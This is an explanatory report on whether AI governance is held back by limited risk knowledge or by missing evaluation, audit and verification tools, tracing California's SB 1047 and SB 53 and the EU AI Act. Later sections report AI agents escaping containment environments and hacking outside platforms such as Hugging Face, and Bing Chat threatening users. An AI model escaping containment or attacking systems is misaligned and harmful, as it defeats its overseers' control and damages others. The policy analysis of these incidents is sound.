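# Whether AI governance is limited by risk knowledge or by tools for acting on it

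## What the question asks

AI governance consists of the laws, institutions and procedures people use to make, carry out and enforce decisions about artificial intelligence. People who want more of it disagree about what holds it back. Some think nobody yet understands the risks well enough to justify binding rules. Others think the evidence is already sufficient but regulators lack the technical means to carry out the rules. A third group blames companies' incentives and weak public institutions.

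California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems built on them. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), these laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Three proposals in the US Congress go further. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. To block a model, a government needs grounds for thinking that a certain kind of model is dangerous and a way to find out whether this model is of that kind.

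### Knowledge and tools

Risk knowledge is what people know about which harms AI can cause, how it can cause them, and how frequent, severe and probable they are. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 is a scientific synthesis that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit. Its glossary defines a hazard as any event or activity with the potential to cause harm, and a risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). People can be certain that a hazard exists but know very little about how large the risk is.

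A governance tool is a technical means of carrying out or checking a rule. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. An audit is a formal review of a model, or of a company's practices, against stated criteria, usually by an outside party. A standard is an agreed technical specification of how a developer can meet a requirement and how others can check that it has. Verification means checking a claim about an AI system or its development without relying on the word of whoever made it.

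These tools depend on each other. Suppose a developer announces that its new model scores too low on a biology test to be dangerous. The test is an evaluation. A standard would specify which test counts, who runs it and what score is too high. An auditor would check the developer's testing against the standard, and verification would establish that the developer tested the same model it later released.

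Knowledge and tools overlap. Bengio and colleagues list weak evaluation methods among the gaps in scientific understanding. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) treat the ability to evaluate models as one of six capacities within technical AI governance, which they define as technical analysis and tools that support the governance of AI. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about a poor test and still disagree about whether it shows a lack of knowledge or a lack of tools. A workable division is to count a procedure as a tool if a regulator could require it of every developer, and to count what anyone learns by running it as knowledge.

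### One rule in four steps

Before a rule changes what a developer does, someone has to identify a hazard, write a requirement and check compliance, and an authority has to enforce the requirement. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) compared UK regulation of content platforms, data protection law, UK financial regulation and the EU's AI Act, and found a similar sequence for regulated firms. All four systems require firms to identify risks, put safeguards in place, monitor for failure, and then improve the safeguards and correct what went wrong. Reed and colleagues argue that such regulation assumes the people responsible can foresee and control the risks of their activity, and that AI that acts autonomously weakens both assumptions.

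Suppose a rule barred developers from releasing any model that gives novices meaningful help in making a biological weapon. Congress is discussing something close to it. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The July text of Representative Lori Trahan's *The Frontier Act* (2026), which she has since revised, defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It listed help with a biological weapon as one kind of incident.

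Legislators need to know how much AI adds to the hazard of biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that general-purpose models can give detailed instructions and troubleshoot laboratory errors. In one study, o3, a model that OpenAI released in 2025, outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. But making a weapon also requires equipment, controlled materials and practical skill, and some experts think these requirements still stop novices.

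The direct way to find out is an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with an AI model and how well they do it with, for instance, only the internet. Early studies found little or no effect, but a later one, which used models without the relevant safeguards, found that they helped substantially. Researchers use harmless stand-in tasks, such as culturing low-risk bacteria, partly because more realistic work might breach national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention.

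Some simple arithmetic shows how much such a study leaves open. Let N be the number of novices who try to make a weapon in a year, p₀ their chance of success without the model, p₁ their chance with it, and H the harm from one success. The model then adds

N × (p₁ − p₀) × H

to the expected harm per year, and more if it also tempts people to try who otherwise would not have. An uplift study estimates p₁ − p₀, and only for the stand-in. Suppose, to invent some figures, that 30% of novices with the model complete the stand-in task and 20% of those without it do. The difference of ten points tells a regulator nothing about N or H, and little about the distance between growing harmless bacteria and making a weapon.

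This ignorance matters most at the second step, when someone has to turn the word "meaningful" into a threshold. Without at least a rough idea of the added harm, the choice is arbitrary. A low threshold may keep useful research assistants off the market to prevent harm that the difficulty of laboratory work already prevents, and a high one may let through the models that worried the drafters.

The threshold also needs a baseline. The July text of *The Frontier Act* covered only assistance "that is not publicly available". A developer could argue that a model which gathers and explains published papers is not covered. A regulator could answer that nobody publishes advice on a novice's own failed experiment. Which reading would protect people better depends on what stops novices, a fact about the risk that drafting cannot establish. The rule may also target the wrong people, since experts still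 debate whether AI mainly enables novices or speeds up those who already have the skills.

Even if science had settled all of this and everyone knew exactly how much help is too much, the rule would still fail at the third step without a test that measures how much help a given model provides. Developers would certify their own models, and no regulator could contradict them. Even a good laboratory test would not be enough on its own. Regulators would also have to confirm that the released version has the same safeguards as the tested one, and results before release do not reliably predict how a model behaves in real use, a problem known as the evaluation gap.

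Developers faced a version of this difficulty in 2025. Anthropic's tests had not definitively shown that Claude Opus 4 had reached the company's danger threshold, but the company could not rule out that further testing would show it, so it released the model with stricter safeguards. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT Agent. A company can choose to be careful when its tests are inconclusive, but a law has to assign the burden of proof. An inconclusive test blocks a release if developers must show that the model is safe, and allows it if the government must show that the model is dangerous. Legislators can therefore base a rule on a weak test, but the burden of proof will then decide many cases that the test should have decided.

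Enforcement requires an agency with the legal power to stop a release and a government willing to use that power against a large company, neither of which science or engineering can supply. Better knowledge and tools still help at this step. Legal responsibility for a machine's failure, as Reed and colleagues explain, depends on whether someone could have foreseen the failure and what precautions they took, so a developer can defend itself by arguing that nobody knew of the risk. Verification gives the agency findings that will survive a challenge. For an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, the agency has to act before release, because a later fine does not recall the copies.

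### The evidence dilemma

A legislator considering whether to wait for better knowledge faces what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Acting too early risks entrenching ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence leaves society exposed to harm that an earlier rule could have prevented. The *International AI Safety Report* makes no policy recommendations, so it leaves open which error is worse.

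Rules based on computing power show the drawback of acting early. Some governance schemes assign risk management duties according to how much computation went into training a model. Developers have since found ways to raise a model's capabilities by using more computation when it answers a question, and a threshold on training computation may miss those gains. The danger of waiting is clearer in the case of the biological weapon, where the most conclusive evidence would be an attack.

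Some of the missing evidence already exists. Bengio and colleagues trace the dilemma partly to gaps in scientific understanding and partly to information that developers have not shared, such as safety problems during development and the results of internal tests. Research can fill the scientific gaps, but developers have to disclose the rest. Rules that require disclosure or incident reports can therefore ease the dilemma, even though the dilemma seems to count against making rules. They add that misaligned incentives and poor coordination persist even when evidence is available. A government with all the evidence it wanted could therefore still govern badly.

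### What makes a constraint binding

Most people in this debate agree that governance needs knowledge, tools and institutions, but they disagree about which shortage matters most. Development economists have a fairly exact way of framing that question. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) argued that governments with limited administrative and political capacity should not work through long lists of desirable reforms. They modelled an economy with many distortions, each of which has a size, τ, and a multiplier, λ. The size is the gap between an activity's value to society and its value to the private people who carry it out. The multiplier is the gain in welfare from reducing the distortion slightly, leaving aside the effects on other distorted activities.

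The most binding constraint is the distortion with the largest λ, which may not be the one with the largest τ. For example, a country may tax foreign borrowing heavily yet gain almost no growth from removing the tax, because its businesses see little worth investing in.

In AI governance, the binding constraint is the input whose improvement would improve governance most if the others stayed the same. Governance improves if rules prevent more harm at the same cost, or the same harm at a lower cost. For the biological-weapon rule, knowing exactly what novices can and cannot do would achieve little if no one could measure how much a model helps them. Even a perfect measurement would be of little use if no agency could stop the model's release.

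The analogy is imperfect. Economists have growth rates to explain, but there is no agreed measure of how well a society governs AI, so any ranking of constraints depends on judgement. Inputs can also partly replace one another. A regulator with a crude test can leave a wide margin of safety, although this will block some harmless models.

What economists call the problem of the second best complicates the question further. Hausmann and colleagues show that cutting the tariff on an intermediate good can lower welfare while another tariff still protects the final product. Similarly, in AI governance, if a standards body perfected a test for the wrong hazard, developers would pass it and the public would feel safer than it was. The binding constraint may also differ between cyberattacks and biological weapons, or between countries, so a single answer may not apply everywhere.

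"What limits AI governance?" also has two readings. It can be about what is scarcest now or about where the next unit of effort should go, such as a research grant or a year of a regulator's time. The answers can differ. Knowledge of how far AI helps novices may be the scarcest input to the biological-weapon rule, but law and treaty restrict the studies that would supply it, so more funding might add little. The lack of a shared format for incident reports is a smaller problem, but it would probably take much less effort to fix. The test for a binding constraint is closer to the second reading because it concerns what an improvement would achieve, though it leaves out how much effort the improvement would take.

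Evidence of scarcity alone can support more than one side. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) concludes that the conditions that could trigger catastrophic risks are still not understood well enough. It also assessed how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI, using public information up to the end of August 2026. Most were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. These results fit a shortage of knowledge and a shortage of tools equally well. They are weaker evidence that institutions are adequate, because public documents can show that an agency exists but not that it would stand up to a developer.

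There are three competing views of what most limits AI governance. The first is that governments know too little about the risks to tell which rules would reduce harm. The second is that they know enough to act but lack the evaluations, audits, standards and verification methods needed to carry out rules. The third is that existing knowledge and tools would already support stronger rules, but companies lack a reason to accept limits and public institutions lack the ability or will to impose them.

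## The case that too little is known about the risks

The view that governments know too little about AI to regulate it well took its present shape in 2024, during a fight over a California bill, SB 1047. The bill, by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest models, and the companies that supply their computing power, to put safeguards in place against catastrophic harm, and would have created a state board to oversee them. Both chambers passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

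In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill singled out models by their cost and the computation behind them, and ignored the settings in which people used them. He argued that a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous, so the bill could make the public feel safer than it was, while a large model would face strict standards even for trivial uses. He agreed with Senator Scott Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and accepted that the state might have to act alone, but he wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. Wiener replied that the bill already had an empirical basis and that leading AI researchers had helped to write it.

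### The argument for waiting

Five days before the veto, seventeen academics published a more careful version of the governor's position, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They argued that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence for the risks that policy addresses should meet a high standard. They do not define the phrase, but it most naturally means a rule that costs a lot and is hard to undo.

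Proponents of this view argue that every rule depends on an account of how the harm comes about. If that account is wrong, the rule fails to prevent the harm and still burdens people, for example by denying researchers access to a useful model. Legislatures seldom repeal such rules quickly, because agencies and compliance departments grow up around them. So the harder a rule is to undo, the better the evidence for it should be. Since scientists still understand little about AI's risks, proponents conclude that lawmakers should fund research and hold off on the rules that are hardest to undo.

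Some arithmetic shows which of these steps matters most. Suppose a rule costs C a year. If it is well aimed, which has probability q, it also prevents harm worth B a year; otherwise it prevents nothing. After one year everyone learns which it is. Compared with waiting out that year, a rule that legislators can repeal at once gains qB − C. A rule that stays in force for T years whatever anyone learns gains only

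qB − C − (1 − q)(T − 1)C

where the last term is the expected cost of being stuck with a bad rule. Take invented figures of B = 30, C = 10, q = ½ and T = 10. The repealable rule is worth 5 more than waiting, and the permanent one 40 less. The case for waiting is therefore strong against rules that are costly and permanent, and weak against cheap ones that legislators can drop. It also assumes that the evidence will arrive during the year of waiting even if nobody passes a rule, and that society can recover from whatever happens in the meantime.

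Bommasani and colleagues did not want governments to sit still. They supported more transparency from developers, thought a registry of capable models might help, and called for an early warning system that would combine laboratory tests with reports of misuse. They also set four milestones for researchers and policymakers:

- a taxonomy of the ways in which AI can cause harm
- research on how much risk AI adds in each case
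- a taxonomy of possible policy interventions
- a blueprint that matches policy responses to conditions, such as a specific capability or a demonstrated harm

The blueprint is the most useful of these. People who disagree about whether AI will ever make large cyberattacks much more likely can still agree now on what a government should do if a model reaches a certain level of skill. But the proposal does not specify that level.

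### Marginal risk

The research milestone relies on marginal risk, which Bommasani and colleagues define as the risk an AI model adds beyond that of existing technology such as search engines. An uplift study tries to measure part of this added risk. If a search engine already gives a would-be attacker the same help, restricting the model has drawbacks but prevents nothing.

Casado (2024), in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, also uses the term "marginal risk", but more narrowly, to mean a new class of risk that forces a fundamental change in policy. Martin Casado, an investor at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gives the example of the early internet, which brought computer worms and made countries more vulnerable the more they relied on computers. He argues that existing law already covers every computer system, so governments should depart from it only once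 they understand what risks AI adds. Otherwise, he warns, they will repeat failures such as the attempts to put backdoors into encryption. He also points to false alarms. Many people thought OpenAI's GPT-2 was too dangerous to release, but far stronger models had since been in use for years with little effect on security, and he saw no meaningful example of deepfakes swaying the 2024 presidential election.

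The choice of definition affects which rules pass the test. If a model made ordinary online fraud ten times as common, Bommasani and colleagues would count that as a large marginal risk. Casado might count no marginal risk, since courts and police already know what fraud is. His definition is useful for warning against new laws that duplicate old ones, but it measures harm poorly.

The false alarms he cites did happen, but they are evidence only about those models and that election. When he wrote, he could fairly describe the debate over marginal risk as mostly hypothetical, but that description is now out of date. Ziosi, Singer and colleagues (2026) report in *Trust but Verify*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, that models have since found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and have broken into outside databases.

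At a conference in December 2024, Casado said that a venture capitalist has an obvious bias and should not drive the conversation about AI policy, but that he had been driving it on SB 1047 (Fortune, 2024).

### Why the worst risks have no reliable probabilities

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a different argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), which is that no estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction deserves a place in policy. Narayanan also signed the proposal by Bommasani and colleagues.

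An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of many similar drivers, but nobody has records of anything similar to extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike larger than any they have observed, because they know how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises. No comparable theory covers technical progress and government, so estimates of AI risk rest on personal judgement, and they differ widely. In a months-long tournament in 2022, in which participants tried to persuade one another, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median forecaster with a strong record put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, and a quarter of the forecasters gave figures close to zero.

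Narayanan and Kapoor show that forecasters' records on other questions are a poor guide to whom to trust about rare events. Their argument compares a forecaster who always gives the true probability with a rival who does the same but never goes below a floor ε, say 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only a fraction ε of events. On those events, the rival's expected extra loss under the logarithmic scoring rule, a standard way of grading forecasts, is of order ε. The gap over all events is therefore of order ε². Random variation in an average of N scores shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so an observer needs about 1/ε⁴ forecasts to tell the two apart. With a floor of 1%, that is a hundred million forecasts, so someone who puts a one-in-a-million risk at 1% could still have an excellent record.

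They add the political premise that a state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They conclude that governments should not use such estimates to justify restricting AI development, and should choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible.

The statistical argument is convincing, but the conclusion about policy needs more support because, as a reader commented on the essay, the uncertainty applies in both directions. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, yet Narayanan and Kapoor say that restrictions are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. They put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions because restrictions limit freedom, which is a value judgement that does not follow from the statistics. Hickman (2024), writing as an employee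 of the forecasting site Metaculus, defends probabilities in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* as a supplement to scenario planning that at least lets others hold forecasters to account. The statistical argument also applies only to unique or very rare events, so it gives no reason to distrust estimates of fraud or cyberattacks, which happen often enough to count.

### Why waiting may not bring the evidence

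In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) mainly challenge the assumption that evidence will arrive by itself. They accept that policy needs evidence, but argue that the existing evidence is biased and that a high standard of proof can make better evidence harder to get.

Developers decide what outsiders learn. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a web-browsing assistant that sometimes turned hostile and threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes, which other developers could have learned from. Researchers also study what they can measure. They can easily detect openly prejudiced statements, and developers can train a model to stop making them, but subtler bias in how the model describes different people remains after the training. A run of good results can also mislead people about rare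 failures. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it was destroyed during a launch, and engineers discounted the warnings partly because of that record.

Some of these biases may overstate the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people who already expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that people who fear extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it, so estimates of extreme risk may be too high. Casper and colleagues have the stronger case on selective disclosure, because a company that finds a fault in its own product has a clear reason to keep quiet about it, and more outside research may never uncover it.

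Casper and colleagues also distrust the motives behind some calls for evidence. Companies resisted regulation on tobacco, acid rain, ozone depletion and climate change by funding doubtful science and insisting that nobody knew enough to act. Casper and colleagues point out that five of the 2024 proposal's seventeen authors had company ties that the document did not disclose. One was a vice president at Meta, and the others had co-founded AI or data companies. Readers were entitled to know this, though it does not refute the proposal's argument. The authors' 2025 follow-up article did list such ties. People still move between policy work and industry. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, for example, helped lead California's expert review of AI policy and now works at Anthropic.

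Newsom requested that review, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), in the month of the veto. It examines the tobacco and energy cases in detail. Tobacco companies had confirmed in their own research that smoking was harmful, while they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. ExxonMobil's researchers predicted global warming well, but the company called such projections speculative. Both industries already had the evidence they said was missing. The comparison with AI is weaker, because many questions about AI's risks are open for its developers too, and the California group declined to attribute the same motives to AI companies. Still, the history shows that regulators need access to a company's files to tell whether its ignorance is real.

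### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues propose a solution that distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about their work. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts concerns process. They argue that ignorance can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules, but that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing knowledge.

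One argument concerns rules that take effect once a model's training passes a certain cost or amount of computation, the feature of SB 1047 that Newsom disliked. Cost and computation are both crude indicators of danger, so such rules will sometimes cover the wrong models. Those mistakes are serious if the threshold determines which models a company may release, but if it only determines which ones must be registered, the result is some unnecessary paperwork.

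Their fifteen objectives fall into four groups:

- **Institutions.** Governments would set up institutes to research risks, evaluate systems and identify good practice.
- **Documentation.** Developers would register advanced models and describe their intended behaviour, their computing resources, their security and any procedure for shutting them down. They would also report their own risk assessments, an independent assessment, their plans for reducing risk and what they observe after release.
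- **Scrutiny.** Governments would see these documents in full and the public would see redacted versions. Courts could compare a defendant's documents with those of its competitors.
- **Warning and tracing.** Developers would report serious incidents and label AI-generated content, and the law would protect whistleblowers.

The scrutiny is meant to change what companies write down. Lawyers commonly advise firms not to record dangers, since a plaintiff may later find the record. Carelessness becomes expensive if every developer has to keep such records and a court can see that a rival took more care.

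In February 2025 Casper and colleagues scored seven jurisdictions against the fifteen objectives. Counting their marks gives the following totals.

| Jurisdiction | In place | Partly in place | Only proposed, in full or in part | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
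| United States | 1 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Brazil | 0 | 0 | 6 | 9 |

Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States each had only one objective in place, a government institute. No jurisdiction let courts compare developers' documents. The scores record what the law required, so they do not show whether the EU's nine measures had produced any evidence. The clearest change since then has come from the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois.

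### The cost of process rules

Casper and colleagues say that process rules usually cost far less than substantive ones, and that the largest developers have already promised to do much of what the fifteen objectives would require. They don't estimate the cost. The promises suggest that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind can afford to comply, but they are little evidence that a company with thirty employees could. The California group warned that heavy requirements can protect large companies from smaller competitors.

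The measures on the list also vary in cost. Registering a model requires filling in a form, while an independent risk assessment requires qualified outsiders, access to the model and funding. If courts can compare companies' documents, a firm that takes fewer precautions than its rivals may lose a lawsuit, which pressures it to change its conduct as well as its paperwork. Casper and colleagues want that pressure, but it means some of their process rules would partly function as substantive rules, and a company's lawyers would treat them that way.

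SB 1047 is hard to classify. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes its main effect as requiring anyone who spent $100 million on a model to write, publish and follow a safety protocol of their own choosing. Requiring developers to write and publish a protocol is process regulation, but requiring them to follow it starts to limit what they can do, even though they wrote it. On this reading, Newsom vetoed a bill much closer to process regulation than his veto message suggests, and the demand for strong evidence blocked the kind of rule that would have produced some evidence.

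Opponents also worry that disclosure will lead to tougher rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers, and that a democracy should not need protection from information. That is a good answer to give the public, but a company that expects the information to count against it will still resist disclosure, even if the paperwork costs little.

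### What disclosure has produced so far

Companies' own reports have already changed expert opinion at least once. Nine months after the veto, the California group wrote that there was more evidence that AI contributes to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons risks and that people might lose control of AI systems. Much of this evidence came from developers. OpenAI had rated the risk from its own models as medium for such weapons, for cyberattacks and for models acting without oversight. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning threshold for help with serious cyberattacks.

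Most of these disclosures were voluntary, and each company used its own scale, so a regulator cannot tell whether OpenAI's "medium" is more or less alarming than Google's early warning. The companies also chose what to test and what to publish. Their disclosures are good enough to show a trend, but much less useful for comparing two models or setting a limit.

The California group concluded from this and from its historical cases that policymakers should consider marginal risk but need not wait for observed harm, since modelling, simulation and comparison with past technologies also count as evidence. For example, people can predict what a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode. The group also answered the worry about permanent rules by arguing that a missing rule can be as hard to correct later as a bad one. The internet's designers built it for a small community of people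 who trusted each other, and the security flaws they left became too deeply embedded to remove. In 1988 a graduate student's program infected between 5% and 10% of all connected machines in a day.

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly one year after he vetoed SB 1047. Wiener wrote the new bill to put the group's recommendations into law, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the California Legislature's floor analysis, large developers must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law also protects employees who report violations. Analysts for the California Assembly called its approach "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047.

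Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports, however, that legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by technology companies, and that late amendments reduced the number of employees who qualify for whistleblower protection. Narrower protection could limit the evidence the law is meant to collect, because employees may know about dangers that their employer leaves out of its reports.

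Another gap appeared in 2026, when AI agents built by OpenAI escaped the environment meant to contain them and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state officials said the incident did not meet the law's threshold for mandatory reporting. Wiener said Newsom should have signed the original bill. The threshold reflected what legislators in 2025 thought a serious incident would look like. Process rules can therefore fail for the same reason that sceptics expect substantive rules to fail, which is that they are designed around a misunderstood risk. The mistake was at least easy to correct, since nobody had to withdraw a product or close an agency. Ziosi and colleagues still support the law as a way to gather evidence, but say that California must make sure it receives enough information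 about serious incidents.

### What remains in dispute

Much of the original disagreement has gone. Bommasani's group, now twenty scholars, published an article on the subject in *Science* in July 2025. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* presents it as advice on how policymakers can build evidence now. The scholars acknowledged that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries had exploited uncertainty to prevent regulation. They urged governments to make major AI companies disclose more about their safety practices, encourage testing before release, monitor harm afterwards and protect outside researchers from legal retaliation. The 2024 proposal had mostly asked for further study of these measures. Casper and colleagues could accept nearly all of them, and had thanked two of the 2024 proposal's authors for discussing the Casper paper with them.

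Not everyone who asks for evidence agrees on disclosure. In *How Should AI Be Regulated*, Andreessen Horowitz still wants governments to rely on existing law first, and to add new laws only if those laws define a marginal risk and address the harm directly. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to limits on development would also stand even if every company published all its test results, because no number of results would yield a reliable probability of extinction.

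The dispute has therefore moved to substantive rules, and it will again have to be settled in California. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare new safety rules, which according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) revived parts of the bill he had vetoed. The recommendations that followed in November, listed in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), include state safety standards, independent testing throughout a model's development, wider incident reporting and a power to order a dangerous model shut down. The state could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors without human input. Alondra Nelson, who had signed the 2024 proposal, was one of the four outside advisers.

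A cap of that kind is a highly committal policy. Newsom's office justifies it by citing dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments and attacked outside platforms. These incidents are strong evidence that developers do not fully control their models, but weaker evidence about what would happen if AI designed its successors, which is the risk the cap addresses. The 2024 proposal never specified how much evidence a highly committal rule would need, so people who agree with it could accept every fact about the incidents and still disagree about the cap.

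## The case that the technical tools are missing

Other AI governance researchers start from the rules governments have already written and find that many depend on techniques nobody has. In *Position*, Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) compared policy documents from the European Union, the United States and China with the state of machine learning research to find out whether developers could meet the documents' requirements and whether regulators could check that they had.

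They read the EU's AI Act. For the United States, they read the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding set of principles from 2022, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked. They also read China's rules on recommendation algorithms and on "deep synthesis", the Chinese term for deepfakes and other generated media. They grouped the technical requirements by subject (training data, computing power, the model or its output) and searched the research literature for ways to meet them.

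### What the rules presuppose

The AI Act says that data sets for high-risk systems should have appropriate statistical properties, with attention to possible bias. To comply, a developer has to decide what counts as an unbiased data set, but researchers have not agreed on a definition of fairness. American and Chinese documents both call for the protection of personal data. But some prompts make language models reveal personal details from their training data, and Reuel and colleagues knew of no robust way to prevent this. The Blueprint promises people a say in how others use data about them, but people outside a company can seldom find out whether it trained a model on their data.

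The Act also presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and the developer must then notify the European Commission. Developers can count their own operations, but in 2024 nobody else had a way to check whether a large training run was under way. They must also evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, but no evaluation existed for many risks. Chinese rules require recommendation algorithms to "actively transmit positive energy", but the known methods of giving a model particular values did not always work, and users could get round them.

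These gaps are of different kinds. Checking a training run is an engineering problem. Fairness is mostly a matter of choosing between definitions, which engineers cannot do on the public's behalf, and better evaluations depend partly on understanding the risks. Reuel and colleagues also picked examples to illustrate their point and did not count how many requirements developers could already meet. Their comparison shows that several rules demand more than current techniques can do, but not how common such rules are.

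They also found a shortage of people. According to figures from 2017, fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs in the United States went into government, and more than 65% joined companies. They cite the groundings of the Boeing 737 as an example of the harm that ignorance inside a regulator can do. Engineers at the Federal Aviation Administration did not fully understand the flight software later implicated in the crashes, so they classed it as low-risk and it escaped closer scrutiny. Limited resources and industry pressure also contributed. The case is only loosely an example of missing tools, because the agency had a procedure for scrutinising dangerous software but lacked the understanding to apply it.

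### A catalogue of open problems

In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel and colleagues turned gaps in the technical tools into a research agenda with 101 example questions. They classify the problems by capacity (what people need to be able to do to govern AI) and by target (the part of an AI system they do it to). The targets are data, computing power, models and deployment. Four of the capacities, assessment, access, verification and security, apply to every target. The other two, operationalisation and ecosystem monitoring, are not tied to particular targets.

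| Capacity | What it allows | An open problem |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Evaluating AI systems and their effects on society | Software easily finds social security numbers in training data, but recognising a copyright infringement takes legal judgement |
| Access | Letting outsiders study models and data | Researchers who can only send a model questions may reach misleading results, but fuller access could expose trade secrets |
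| Verification | Checking claims about a system | Users cannot confirm that the model answering them is the one an auditor examined |
| Security | Preventing theft, tampering and misuse | With a little extra training, people can adapt a downloaded model to harmful uses |
| Operationalisation | Turning aims into technical requirements | The amount of computation used in training is a crude sign of danger, and nobody has settled on a better one |
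| Ecosystem monitoring | Following how AI develops and what it does | Public databases of AI incidents rely on news reports, so they miss incidents that companies keep quiet |

The verification problem can be solved in theory. A developer loads its model and all its filters into secure hardware that can attest to exactly what it is running. After an auditor examines the system, the hardware issues a certificate, which goes into a public registry. Every later answer to a user also carries a certificate, which will not match the one in the registry if the developer has changed anything. But the scheme requires a lot of extra computation, and developers may update their models more often than auditors can examine them, in which case most certificates would soon be out of date.

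Reuel and colleagues built the catalogue from the literature and from sessions with more than 30 researchers and practitioners. They had first searched for academic work on the technical side of AI governance and found nothing. The method suits a young field, but technical experts who set out to list technical problems will find many, so the length of the list is not evidence that these problems hold governance back more than others do.

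Reuel and colleagues say that decision-makers often have too little information to identify where intervention is needed or to judge whether it would work, and that the tools for carrying out proposals are often lacking too. Ecosystem monitoring consists largely of producing risk knowledge, and they describe detailed threat models (accounts of how a particular harm would come about) as relatively underexplored. It is therefore a misreading to cite the paper for the view that the risks are well enough understood.

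Bucknall, one of its two lead authors, later gave an example in which the lack of risk knowledge is hard to separate from the lack of tools. *An Overview of Technical AI Governance* (Bucknall, 2025) cites an index from Stanford researchers that scores developers on how much they disclose. Developers averaged 89% for the capabilities of their models, 47% for risks, 31% for measures against those risks and 15% for effects on society. Bucknall suggested that the last score may be so low partly because developers have no good way to measure those effects. If so, the lack of tools is contributing to the lack of knowledge, and a disclosure law alone would produce little information about those effects.

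### Labelling AI-generated content

Bucknall usually cites watermarking as an example of policy moving faster than the technology. A watermark is a signal in AI-generated content that people cannot perceive but a matching detector can find. Policymakers took up the idea before anyone knew whether a watermark could survive a deliberate attempt to remove it.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies whose systems generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. The marking must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible" (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). Systems that only help with standard editing are exempt. A large company can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the rule. Deepfakes and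 AI-generated text published on matters of public interest also need a visible label (SCL, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). The duties took effect on 2 August 2026, and a grace period for marking the output of older systems ended on 2 December.

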